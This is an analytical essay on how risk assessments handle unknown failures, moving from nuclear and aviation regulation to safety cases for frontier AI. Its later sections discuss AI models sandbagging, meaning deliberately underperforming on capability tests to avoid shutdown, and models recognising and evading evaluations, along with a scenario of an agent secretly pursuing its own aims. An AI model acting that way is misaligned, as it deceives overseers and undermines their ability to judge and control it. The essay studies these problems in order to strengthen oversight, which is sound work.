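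The argument that reactors differ can be used to exclude every accident. An analyst can leave out Chernobyl because of its design, Fukushima because of its site and Three Mile Island because owners have since improved their control rooms, and the remaining group will never have had an accident. Downer and Ramana complain that governments have dismissed disasters as one-offs in a similar way. Choosing a narrower group can also raise the estimate. Cochran counted only boiling-water reactors with the same early types of containment as Fukushima's and found three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, or about 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, the highest rate in the comparison.

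It is hard to tell from so few accidents whether reactors have become safer. Two of the three happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, which suggests progress, but there would be about a one in six chance of at least two happening that early even if the risk had never changed. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning, depending on the database, but with so few events this does not show that the improvements failed.

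The small number of accidents also limits the comparison with current American PRAs. From one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, Siu and colleagues calculate a 90% range of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for American plants. The average frequency calculated in the PRAs, about 5 × 10⁻⁵, lies within this range. If that average had applied throughout, the chance of at least one accident would have been about 17%, so Three Mile Island alone does not refute the PRAs. The record does not confirm them either, because it is also consistent with a rate more than ten times higher. Siu and colleagues reject using the global estimates to regulate particular plants, but accept that a large discrepancy should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

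Analysts can get more data by counting lesser events. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranks accidents by their cost in dollars and includes over three times as many as studies that use only the official international scale. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) complements PRA with statistics on precursors, which are incidents that could have developed into core damage. Precursors can reveal unlisted combinations of failures before a core melts. But to estimate an accident rate from them, analysts have to estimate how close each incident came to a meltdown. They usually use a PRA for this, so an omission in the PRA can carry over into the accident rate.

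## What is relied on when a failure can be neither listed nor estimated?

A regulator who cannot list a failure or estimate its rate can still require protection that would work against many causes. Drouin and colleagues rely on such protection for unknown omissions. For changes to a reactor's licence, such as keeping a diesel generator out of service for longer, the NRC sets out the requirements in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174.

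### Five conditions for changing a reactor's licence

The NRC expects a proposed change to meet five conditions:

- It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
- The owner monitors its effects.

The PRA is mainly evidence for the fourth condition, and the owner must still meet the others even if its result is good. The NRC will consider a change that raises core damage frequency by less than 10⁻⁶ per year without a calculation of the plant's total frequency. If the increase is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per year, the owner must show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ per year. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

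The NRC considered a more generous policy that would have let owners drop any measure that did little to reduce overall risk, as long as the plant stayed adequately safe. It chose the stricter one because of uncertainty, and because new safety issues kept emerging even in a mature industry. In a draft white paper, the NRC (1999) had counted caution, in the sense of asking "what if we are wrong", among the main strengths of traditional regulation.

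Suppose a plant's PRA omits a flood that could reach the diesel generators because nobody has thought of it. Defence in depth gives the plant four layers: a design that withstands hazards and avoids disturbances, equipment that prevents core damage, a containment that holds radioactive material, and siting and emergency plans that protect the public. The flood might defeat the equipment that prevents core damage, but the containment could still hold and people could evacuate. An owner who proposes a change to the plant must check that it does not seriously weaken any layer. The check can't rely on the PRA alone, because the PRA leaves out "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms or phenomena".

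Safety margins protect against loads, whatever their cause. For example, engineers design a containment to withstand a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The same strength would help in an unforeseen accident that put less pressure on the containment.

The limit on added risk offers less protection, because the analyst calculates the increase with the same PRA. If the flood would swamp both diesels, taking one out for maintenance doesn't increase the risk from the flood. But if the flood would reach only one diesel, the plant could lose all its diesel power while the other is out for maintenance, and the PRA would not include that increase in risk.

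Monitoring could show that the remaining diesel is starting less reliably, or that water is getting into a cable duct. The NRC wants measures that track the risk and reveal a decline long before it endangers the public. But such measures would give no warning of a flood that comes once in a thousand years.

Owners can erode this protection by relying on it twice. Suppose an owner buys a portable pump, credits it in the PRA, and uses the lower calculated risk to justify removing a permanent pump. The calculated risk may end up unchanged, but the plant has gained no protection against unlisted failures and may have lost some. The separate condition on defence in depth is meant to prevent this. The NRC also warns owners against relying too heavily on procedures in place of equipment.

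### Three barriers with a shared cause

Suppose three barriers each fail in 1% of demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. The chance of losing all three is then:

(0.05 × 0.01) + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴

That is about 500 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

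| Illustrative design | If all failures are independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three barriers, 5% of failures shared | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A fourth barrier with the same weakness | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three barriers, each half as likely to fail | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three barriers, 1% of failures shared | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A fourth barrier without the weakness | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

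Adding another barrier of the same kind achieves almost nothing, while a different kind of barrier cuts the risk a hundredfold.

If just one failure in 10,000 disabled all three barriers, the one-in-a-million estimate would double. To rule that out, by the rule of three, engineers would need to see about 30,000 failures without one that disabled all three. No plant will ever record that many failures, so a claim of independence has to rest on how the barriers are built.

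The NRC therefore asks owners to look for "coupling factors", the dependencies that would let one cause disable several components. Engineers can defend against the cause or remove the coupling, for example by putting pumps in separate rooms, buying them from different manufacturers, or using equipment that works on different physical principles. Removing the coupling is one of the few ways to act against a cause that nobody has identified, because an engineer can see that two pumps share a room without knowing what might go wrong there.

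### Ceilings on reliability claims

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also limits the reliability an owner may claim for a system that relies on redundant or diverse parts, because a common cause could make those parts fail together. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) sets the general limit at one failure in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods could support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. An owner with exceptionally good data can argue for a better figure.

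In the three-barrier example, the ceiling would raise the estimate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. That is still 50 times too low if 5% of failures are shared, so a ceiling limits the most extreme claims but does not replace an analysis of shared causes.

The limit for software is stricter. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) allows a claim of no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system, and even that requires evidence of excellent development and a searching independent examination. Without a sufficiently robust justification, the owner can claim only about three failures in ten demands. ONR also warns inspectors about owners who combine small claims for several low-grade systems, which together should not reduce the estimated frequency of an accident sequence by more than about a factor of ten.

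Software needs a separate limit because copies of a program contain the same faults and may receive the same inputs, so if one copy fails, the others are likely to fail too. The number of tests required also limits the reliability that testing can support. According to ONR, it takes about 46,000 failure-free tests to support a failure probability of one in 10,000 with 99% confidence. One in 100,000 would take ten times as many.

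However, the ceiling applies only to claims made with 95–99% confidence, and ONR may accept a lower best estimate for use in a PRA. The same 46,000 tests would support a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 50% confidence, roughly a seventh of the ceiling. The calculated risk could then leave out most of the doubt that limited the engineering claim.

At Sizewell B, the reactor's two protection systems were supposed to fail together in no more than one in 10 million demands. The designers combined a computer-based primary system, with a failure probability of one in 1,000 per demand, with a secondary system at one in 10,000. They could multiply these figures only if the secondary system was no more likely to fail when the primary had failed. If it failed in 1% of those cases, the combined figure would be one in 100,000, a hundred times the target. The safety case relied on the secondary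 system being simple hardware.

Despite much research, ONR still considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently. When the required reliability is above the ceiling, ONR normally expects a simple hardware backup, but it may accept two different computer systems after a special review.

These figures may change, as ONR plans to review its software guide by December 2026 and has published new draft principles for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Neither the draft principle on programmable safety systems nor its 2014 counterpart contains a number, because ONR puts the software limit in its guidance to inspectors.

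### Why aviation gives software no failure rate

Under section 25.1309 of the American civil aviation rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, regardless of its probability, so an engineer who calculates that a valve will fail once in a trillion hours must still design the aircraft to survive its failure. ONR has a similar rule for random failures in the systems that provide a safety function.

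By the rule of three, confirming the number directly would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. The ban on single failures still protects passengers if the estimate for the valve is badly wrong.

Aviation regulators do not ask for a failure probability for software. Developers assign each program a level based on the worst failure it could contribute to, and the level determines which of DO-178C's objectives they must meet, such as tracing each requirement to code and tests. DO-178C gives no credit for software reliability models, on the grounds that their results cannot be trusted. Nuclear regulators also consider how software was developed. A joint position published by ONR holds that testing the finished code is not enough to assess its safety.

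An aircraft's fault tree therefore mostly covers hardware, and a total of one in a billion holds only if the software contains no dangerous error. Ord and colleagues would call this figure the risk given that the argument is sound. ONR's approach makes the doubt more visible because the total can include a number for software. But aviation could not simply adopt ONR's ceiling, because a protection system acts only on demand, whereas flight-control software runs throughout the flight. One failure in 10,000 hours would be 100,000 times the permitted rate for a catastrophe.

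Both aviation rules can fail if engineers misjudge the consequences of a failure. On Boeing's 737 MAX, the MCAS software could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing had rated this failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it, so the ban on single failures did not apply. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The software had met its specification, so checking the code against that specification would not have revealed the problem. A ban on single failures can protect against a cause that nobody has listed, but only if someone has recognised the catastrophe that the cause could lead to.

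### Starting small and being able to stop

Operators can also limit how much harm a mistake could do while the safety case is least tested. For nuclear facilities, ONR wants as much testing as practicable before radioactive material arrives, when an error can't release radiation. Testing starts with components and moves up to complete systems.

The benefit of keeping a fleet small depends on how long operators take to recognise a problem. Suppose a new type of vehicle has an unlisted fault that causes an accident in one of every 1,000 trips, and operators need a year to identify it. If each vehicle makes 100 trips in that year, the expected number of accidents is ten for a fleet of 100 vehicles and 0.5 for a fleet of five.

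The small fleet might have no accident, and the operator could then expand it with the fault still present. If the fault also causes a near miss in one of every 50 trips, five vehicles would produce about ten near misses in a year. The operator would then have a good chance of finding the fault, if someone records and investigates them. A fault that causes accidents without near misses could easily go undetected in the trial.

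Some operations are also easier to reverse than others. An airline can ground an aircraft within hours, but a reactor's fuel needs cooling long after shutdown. In its 2026 draft, ONR asks owners who plan a period of heightened risk to consider how they could reverse the situation or regain control, and to monitor whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. ONR does not accept a short duration as the only justification, and it tells inspectors to watch for owners who keep extending the period.

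It also tells owners not to rely on averaging the risk over a longer time. If a plant spends ten days at a core damage frequency of 10⁻³ per year and the rest of the year at 10⁻⁵, its average for the year is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. That is within the limit of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ used in the earlier examples, even though the frequency during those ten days is 20 times the limit.

### Can protection work against a cause nobody knows?

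Engineers must choose a load before they can add a margin to it. At Fukushima, TEPCO's last official estimate of the tsunami was 6.1 metres. Adding 20% would have given 7.3 metres, about half the height the water reached. A stronger containment also does not restore electrical power. Margins help when an unlisted cause produces a familiar kind of load that is not too much larger than expected.

How a structure fails matters too. ONR asks for metal components that fail gradually and predictably, and for civil structures whose failures people can detect in time to act. A pipe that leaks before it breaks gives operators a chance to respond even if they don't know why it cracked. Designing for gradual, detectable failure is often a better defence against unforeseen causes than adding margin to a part that fails suddenly.

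Barriers can fail from the same unlisted cause, as the diesels and switchgear at Fukushima did. Removing visible couplings reduces this danger, but some are hard to see, such as an ambiguous specification that two separate software teams both misread. An extra barrier can also introduce faults. ONR notes that security features make a computer system more complex and may create new ways for it to fail. The case for another barrier is therefore strongest when the barrier is simple and differs from the others in ways that an outsider can check.

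Another objection to generic protection is that an owner with several barriers may search less carefully for hazards that could defeat them. Regulators partly address this. The NRC requires an acceptable PRA as well as defence in depth, and ONR says that commissioning tests should not be the main way to find design errors. A failed barrier may also go unnoticed while the others still work, but regular tests of each barrier can expose such failures.

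But these rules do not fully restore the incentive to search for faults. Once a software developer has enough evidence to claim one failure in 10,000 demands, it cannot use more evidence to claim a lower rate unless ONR makes an exception. Further searching may still reveal faults that the developer would then have to pay to fix. Regulators have to judge the search separately, and should not treat the number of barriers as evidence that it was thorough.

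### Is the unknown failure being credited?

Claim limits credit an unlisted doubt, because the doubt weakens the claim. An owner whose evidence points to one failure in 100,000 demands may have to claim one in 10,000, and the regulator doesn't have to say what might be wrong with the evidence. Requiring extra strength for unknown loads also credits an unlisted doubt, because the doubt changes the design.

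Defence in depth, monitoring and staged operation make the outcome depend less on whether the risk estimate is right. Regulators require them partly because unlisted failures exist, but these measures do not quantify the resulting doubt or add it to the estimated risk. A plant with good containment and one with poor containment can have the same calculated core damage frequency, but an unlisted cause of core damage would do far less harm at the first.

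Measures such as defence in depth are useful when nobody can agree on a number, but they are hard to adjust. A regulator who suspects that one design has twice as many unlisted failures as another cannot require twice as much defence in depth. ONR comes closest to adjusting the allowance for how much is unknown, because it lowers the ceiling for complex and novel systems, although how far to lower it is still a matter of judgement.

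## Which uncertainties do safety cases for advanced AI take into account today?

Researchers began to adapt the safety case to advanced AI systems in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that a developer could make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system lacks the capability to cause a given harm. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would stop the system from causing the harm, and in a trustworthiness argument, that the system would behave well even though it could cause the harm. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

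Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched an inability argument for a model of the time. The developer lists the capabilities that would make serious harm possible, then gives evidence that the model has none of them. The paper did not claim that such a case would be sound or sufficient, even for near-term systems.

An inability argument is simple because developers take no credit for safeguards, so they do not have to show that the safeguards work. The evidence is harder to interpret because it consists mostly of tests that the system failed. The system may have failed because it lacks the ability, but also because the testers prompted it badly or chose the wrong test, or because it held back without their noticing.

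### From a claim about cyberattacks to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument in detail. It focuses on cyberattacks because researchers understood that risk relatively well. Staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wrote the template for a hypothetical system, so it contains no real test results.

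The main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a risk figure. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques people already understand and observe, and novel ones.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a "technical non-expert" finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. This attacker has some technical skill but knows little about cybersecurity, and has a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The system gives "uplift" if it makes this person as effective as an attacker in a higher tier, such as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

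The developer uses proxy tasks to test this, because nobody can test it by attacking a power station. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A computer can mark the result, and the challenges can test many skills at many levels of difficulty.

The developer also needs to know what a score means. Suppose, for illustration, that non-experts with only a search engine solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts who use the AI system solve 25%, the developer can argue that it does not raise them to the apprentices' level. Goemans and colleagues would also test the system as an automated agent, because an attacker might build one that performs better than a person who only asks the system questions.

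These safety cases require the developer to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities, but not every risk model, because a system too weak for the easiest ones is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This works like a bounding analysis in a probabilistic risk assessment, but only if the same tasks are difficult for AI systems and people. A system might be of no use to beginners, who cannot tell which of its suggestions are wrong, and still save an expert weeks of work.

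Uplift also measures gains in skill but not in volume, so a system that let an apprentice run a hundred times as many phishing campaigns, each no better than before, would pass. Goemans and colleagues list this as a problem for further research.

### How each doubt enters the case

Goemans and colleagues include defeaters in their argument diagram, next to the claims they could undermine. The table groups the main doubts and shows what each one changes.

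| Doubt | What Goemans and colleagues propose | How the doubt enters |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap: attackers get more out of the system than testers did | Improve prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort adds little, and set a conservative threshold | A margin of unstated size |
| Missing risk pathways among conventional attacks | Have outside experts and government agencies check the risk models | An expert's confidence |
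| Missing risk pathways among novel attacks | Monitor after release, revise the case, and take the system offline if necessary | A condition of use |
| Unrepresentative tasks | Compare the tasks with human experiments, and seek expert opinion and outside validation | An expert's confidence, partly based on experiments |
| The model recognises a test and underperforms | Fine-tune it on successful solutions and watch for sudden jumps in capability | Mostly a caveat |
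| Later change to the threats or to the system's use | Follow a written procedure for revising the case | A condition of use |

No developer in the table adjusts a measured result to account for the uncertainty. They have no risk estimate to adjust, but they could adjust the test score.

In the example, non-experts score 25% with the AI system's help, and apprentices score 40%. The system passes if the developer sets the threshold at 30% to leave a margin. If attackers later build tools that add 10 points, non-experts reach 35%, still below the apprentices, so the margin was sufficient. If the tools add 20 points, non-experts reach 45%, and the main claim may be false even though the developer followed the template. Goemans and colleagues recommend "sufficiently conservative" thresholds but give no method for choosing them.

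A developer that has recorded how much earlier models' scores rose after release could add the typical rise to the new model's score. Reviewers could then dispute a specific figure instead of a vague claim that the estimate is "conservative". Past gains may not predict a new model's gains well, so the developer would still need to add some margin.

More test questions would not remove the elicitation gap. If the system fails all 30 challenges in a suite, the rule of three puts its success rate on similar challenges below 10%, but that bound applies only to the prompts and tools the testers used. Some attackers may also have better training data, such as a state's private database of software weaknesses. Goemans and colleagues again rely on a conservative threshold to cover this gap.

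The test tasks may also be unrepresentative. The developer chooses them and wants to release the system, which Goemans and colleagues note gives it a reason to pick tasks the system does badly. Scores on separate skills may also understate what the system can do when an attack combines them. Even the human experiments are imperfect, since volunteers may be less motivated than criminals.

### Tests that a model recognises

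Goemans and colleagues use "sandbagging" to mean that a system deliberately underperforms in a test, for example to avoid being shut down. Their main safeguard is fine-tuning, which here means further training on worked solutions. If a system can solve the test's challenges but does not, this training should raise its scores. They argue that a system could resist this training only if its capabilities had jumped suddenly, which the developer might notice by comparing it with earlier models in the same family.

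They also explain how the check could fail. The worked solutions may be poor, or may use a method that the system cannot learn even though it has a successful method of its own. The training may also fail to carry over to new challenges. They leave these objections to be answered in a full safety case.

In 2024 they considered it very unlikely that existing models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, and thought sandbagging less relevant to a safety case about human misuse. The first point concerned the models of 2024, so a developer cannot rely on it for later models. The second is only partly right, because a deliberately low score misleads a reviewer equally whether the danger comes from a criminal using the system or from the system acting alone.

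### Attacks that nobody has described

For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues replace testing with three kinds of evidence: that the developer monitors the system and the wider threat, that it will revise the safety case if something new appears, and that it can take the system offline quickly. They name two defeaters: harm could happen before anyone notices, and the developer would lose a great deal of money by withdrawing the product. A developer that has released a model for others to download cannot withdraw it.

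Doubt about unlisted attacks has turned part of an inability argument into a control argument. For conventional attacks, the developer claims that the system could not help attackers even without safeguards. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring and shutdown, which are safeguards, and so has to show that they work.

The template also contains side-claims that each list is complete. Goemans and colleagues assume two of these without giving evidence. The first is that they have considered everything relevant about the proxy tasks, and the second is that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate a system's ability. They regard a third as true by definition, namely that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack.

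But their definitions of conventional and novel attacks leave a gap. A conventional attack uses techniques that are both well understood and currently observed, while a novel attack uses unknown methods that depend on speculative AI capabilities. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has tried fits neither definition. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would easily close the gap, but the monitoring would then have to cover more attacks.

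These assumptions correspond to what the NRC calls completeness uncertainty. Goemans and colleagues say this may be the core challenge for AI safety cases, and ask how many risk models and test setups would be enough. A reactor owner who left a known part of the PRA without justification could expect the NRC to reject the application. The AI template clearly marks the assumption but gives reviewers no rule for deciding whether to accept it.

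### How confident could anyone be in such a case?

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a small, seven-component part of the cyber template. With either of Bloomfield and Rushby's two methods, multiplying confidence or adding up doubts, every component needs about 99.3% confidence for the overall claim to reach 95%.

The next table extends the same calculations to other starting points.

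| Confidence in each of seven components | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

An argument with 30 components would need about 99.8% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future, such as how attackers will use a system next year.

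They limit the result to arguments in which every claim must hold and the claims are independent. A second, different argument for the same claim could raise confidence. How much it helps depends on what the two arguments share, as Littlewood and Wright found for software. For instance, an automated test and an experiment with human users might both rest on the same unrepresentative challenges.

Like Bishop and colleagues, they separate the strength of a claim from confidence in it. A developer might have little confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, but more confidence that the chance of a given amount of damage is below some limit. The cyber template doesn't set such a limit.

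To estimate the individual figures, they use language models in place of human experts in the Delphi method, which collects estimates from a panel. But models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that an estimate is correct.

Their advice on defeaters does not depend on these numbers. They want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The developer decides which doubts to tackle first by considering how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the logic of the case, how much it would lower confidence in the main claim, and how much work it would take to resolve. An unlikely doubt that would invalidate the whole argument can therefore come before a likely one that would weaken a single step.

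### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Advocates of AI safety cases justify them by pointing to the use of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. That comparison gives the advocates no support unless they adopt the techniques these industries use.

Their main complaint is that, in the AI proposals, developers mostly write the case when they want to release a finished system. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and not just because test aircraft did not crash. AI developers also make such decisions. They may change the training data to limit knowledge of biological weapons, or choose a design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to follow.

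If a developer adopts a design that makes the system's reasoning harder to read, its test scores might not change, but reviewers would have less reason to trust them. A safety case built only from those scores would not account for this added uncertainty.

Goemans and colleagues deliberately limited their template to release decisions and expected developers to write other cases for training. Feakins and colleagues criticize this approach too, because separate cases for each stage make it easy to miss how a decision at one stage affects the next.

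They also criticise the claim about novel cyberattacks, which the template supports with evidence but no argument. The gap is substantive because the developer has evidence of monitoring but claims that there is no risk. The missing argument would have to explain why monitoring would catch a new attack before it caused unacceptable harm, and Goemans and colleagues' own defeaters suggest that it might not.

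Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution, but it does not show that an opposing case would fail as a supplement to the safety case.

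Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks writing safety cases makes developers reason worse, and would rather they focused on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. But the Nimrod case shows that an organisation can produce the document without doing that work, so their answer depends on whether anyone enforces the proper method.

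### How much of the older method can AI developers use?

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence of the AI researchers in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They argue that the older methods assume a system with a precise specification, a stable design and failure modes that analysts can work out in advance. Developers train an AI model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. They cannot trace a dangerous capability to a design decision the way an aircraft engineer might trace a fault to a valve.

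Records of how a developer trained a model will not reveal everything the model can do, but they can show why a test result might be misleading, for example because the test questions were in the training data.

Lee and colleagues identify two further doubts that the cyber template handles poorly. Many AI systems have no agreed standard of correct behaviour, so developers compare them with whatever people used before. For example, a government department might replace human evaluators of tenders with an AI system and show that it makes no more mistakes than they did. How strongly this supports the safety case depends on how accurate the evaluators were, which perhaps nobody ever tested.

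The other uncertainty is whether the system has changed since its safety case was written. A company may build its product on another firm's model, and that firm may change the model without telling the company, which leaves the safety case out of date. Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in a case to live measurements and updating the case after each change. They also offer reusable argument patterns for four situations: finding new capabilities through testing, comparing a system with an existing one, updating a model, and deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold.

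These patterns should make standard doubts harder to overlook. Like the generic lists that EPRI compiled for reactors, they help less with doubts specific to one system.

### Doubts about the person who decides

Someone could approve a good safety case without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers this more likely now that developers work under time pressure and can have AI systems write the documents.

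One proposal is that the decision-maker state in writing that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement covers the decision, how it is framed, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. The decision-maker must be able to explain, reason about, challenge and revise each of these, and predict what would follow from a change. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters. Even a feeling of unease is a reason to look for a defeater (a reason the safety argument may be wrong).

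The method also covers simplifications. Every model contains statements that are not strictly true, such as that a score in a capture-the-flag test measures skill in real attacks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call these "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and ask the writers of a case to find them and show that each is true enough for the decision. NUREG-1855 does not count simplifications as model uncertainty, so the method is stricter than the NRC's rule in this respect. But someone still has to judge what is "true enough", just as someone had to judge what was "credible" under the nuclear rules.

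They tried the method on two scenarios. In the first, a fictional robotics company considers using an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people, and worries that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. The second is Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. Team members played the people involved. They found that they could apply the method, and looking for weak simplifications led them to change the system and the argument. They have not yet used the proposed tests on real decision-makers, so nobody knows how well the tests would expose a lack of understanding.

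A firm that builds on someone else's model, like the robotics company, would benefit from a safety case for that model, as an aircraft maker would from one for an engine. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report that AI developers do not make such cases available, although Google DeepMind has published material that could serve as one for the danger of secret aims.

### What developers and the law require

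For the most capable models, a cyber inability argument may no longer be possible. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted its largest planned training run in August while it rewrote its safety rules. "Critical" is the higher of two levels in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and applies to capabilities that could create entirely new ways to cause severe harm. A developer whose model might have reached that level has to argue from safeguards or from the model's behaviour rather than from inability. The template is still relevant to weaker models and to harms that the strongest ones cannot yet cause.

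The doubts about testing still matter because developers use tests to decide which level a model has reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may get from the model. It also lets some evaluations count as evidence that a model has not crossed a threshold. A lower bound cannot by itself exclude any higher value, so these two positions are consistent only if OpenAI adds a margin.

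The framework calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. OpenAI says, for example, that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic, another developer, gave the same reason in May 2025 for releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons. Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*) reported in December that OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk.

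OpenAI's rule gives doubt more weight than the NRC's test for rival models. The NRC treats a model uncertainty as key only if a credible alternative would change the decision. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer can need stronger safeguards just because its evidence cannot rule out the danger. The rule is workable because it usually leads to more protection rather than a ban. Its strictness depends on what counts as ruling something out, which OpenAI leaves to "holistic judgment".

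OpenAI treats some other uncertainties as conditions on its justification for accepting a model's risks. It says it documents this justification and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before release. It also describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory.

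The second of those levels shows how hard it is to account for a model that recognises tests. A model reaches it partly by being able to evade detection reliably across many kinds of evaluation, so a developer needs an evaluation that detects the ability to defeat evaluations. The 2025 Preparedness Framework had already listed sandbagging as a research category, for which OpenAI was still developing tests, rather than a tracked category. To be tracked, a risk had to be measurable, among other criteria. That requirement is sensible for setting thresholds, but it means that a danger can go untracked because nobody knows how to measure it.

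OpenAI wrote its May 2026 governance framework mainly to comply with two sets of rules. When it published the document, the company said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for limitations, changes and uncertainty in the sources of the risk (such as capabilities that improve after the assessment), the assessment itself (such as tests that fail to bring out a capability, known as the elicitation gap) and the safeguards (which people might circumvent). The Code also lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration. It therefore explicitly credits the elicitation gap and later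 change, but it does not specify the size of the margin or a method for calculating it.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate, and must summarise those assessments when they release a new model. The law does not set a safety margin or an acceptable level of risk. A developer could comply with a framework that gives little weight to uncertainty, although critics could read it.

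California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "foreseeable and material risk", and OpenAI uses the same words in its framework. This excludes failures that nobody could have foreseen. Developers must still report serious incidents, which can include such failures once they have happened.

### Safety cases before the next stage of training

OpenAI has since begun to move safety cases to an earlier stage. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models are complex in new ways.

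The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. The guidelines partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint about timing, but they also create a separate safety case for one stage, which Feakins and colleagues warned against.

The guidelines treat test recognition more seriously than the 2024 cyber template, which treated it mostly as a caveat. OpenAI wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds beyond which they must stop. These thresholds would protect people only as well as developers can detect recognition, because a model that recognised tests without showing it would stay below them.

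IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes who would review the documents. Several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a training run. One person's unresolved doubt could therefore stop a run even if the others were not persuaded. This is similar to the Assurance 2.0 rule that an open defeater leaves the main claim unsupported, but here the doubt directly affects the decision. OpenAI also proposes to hold the managers in charge of training responsible for the safety case in their performance reviews. However, all the reviewers would work for the developer, so the proposal lacks the outside challengers that Barrett and colleagues recommended in 2025.

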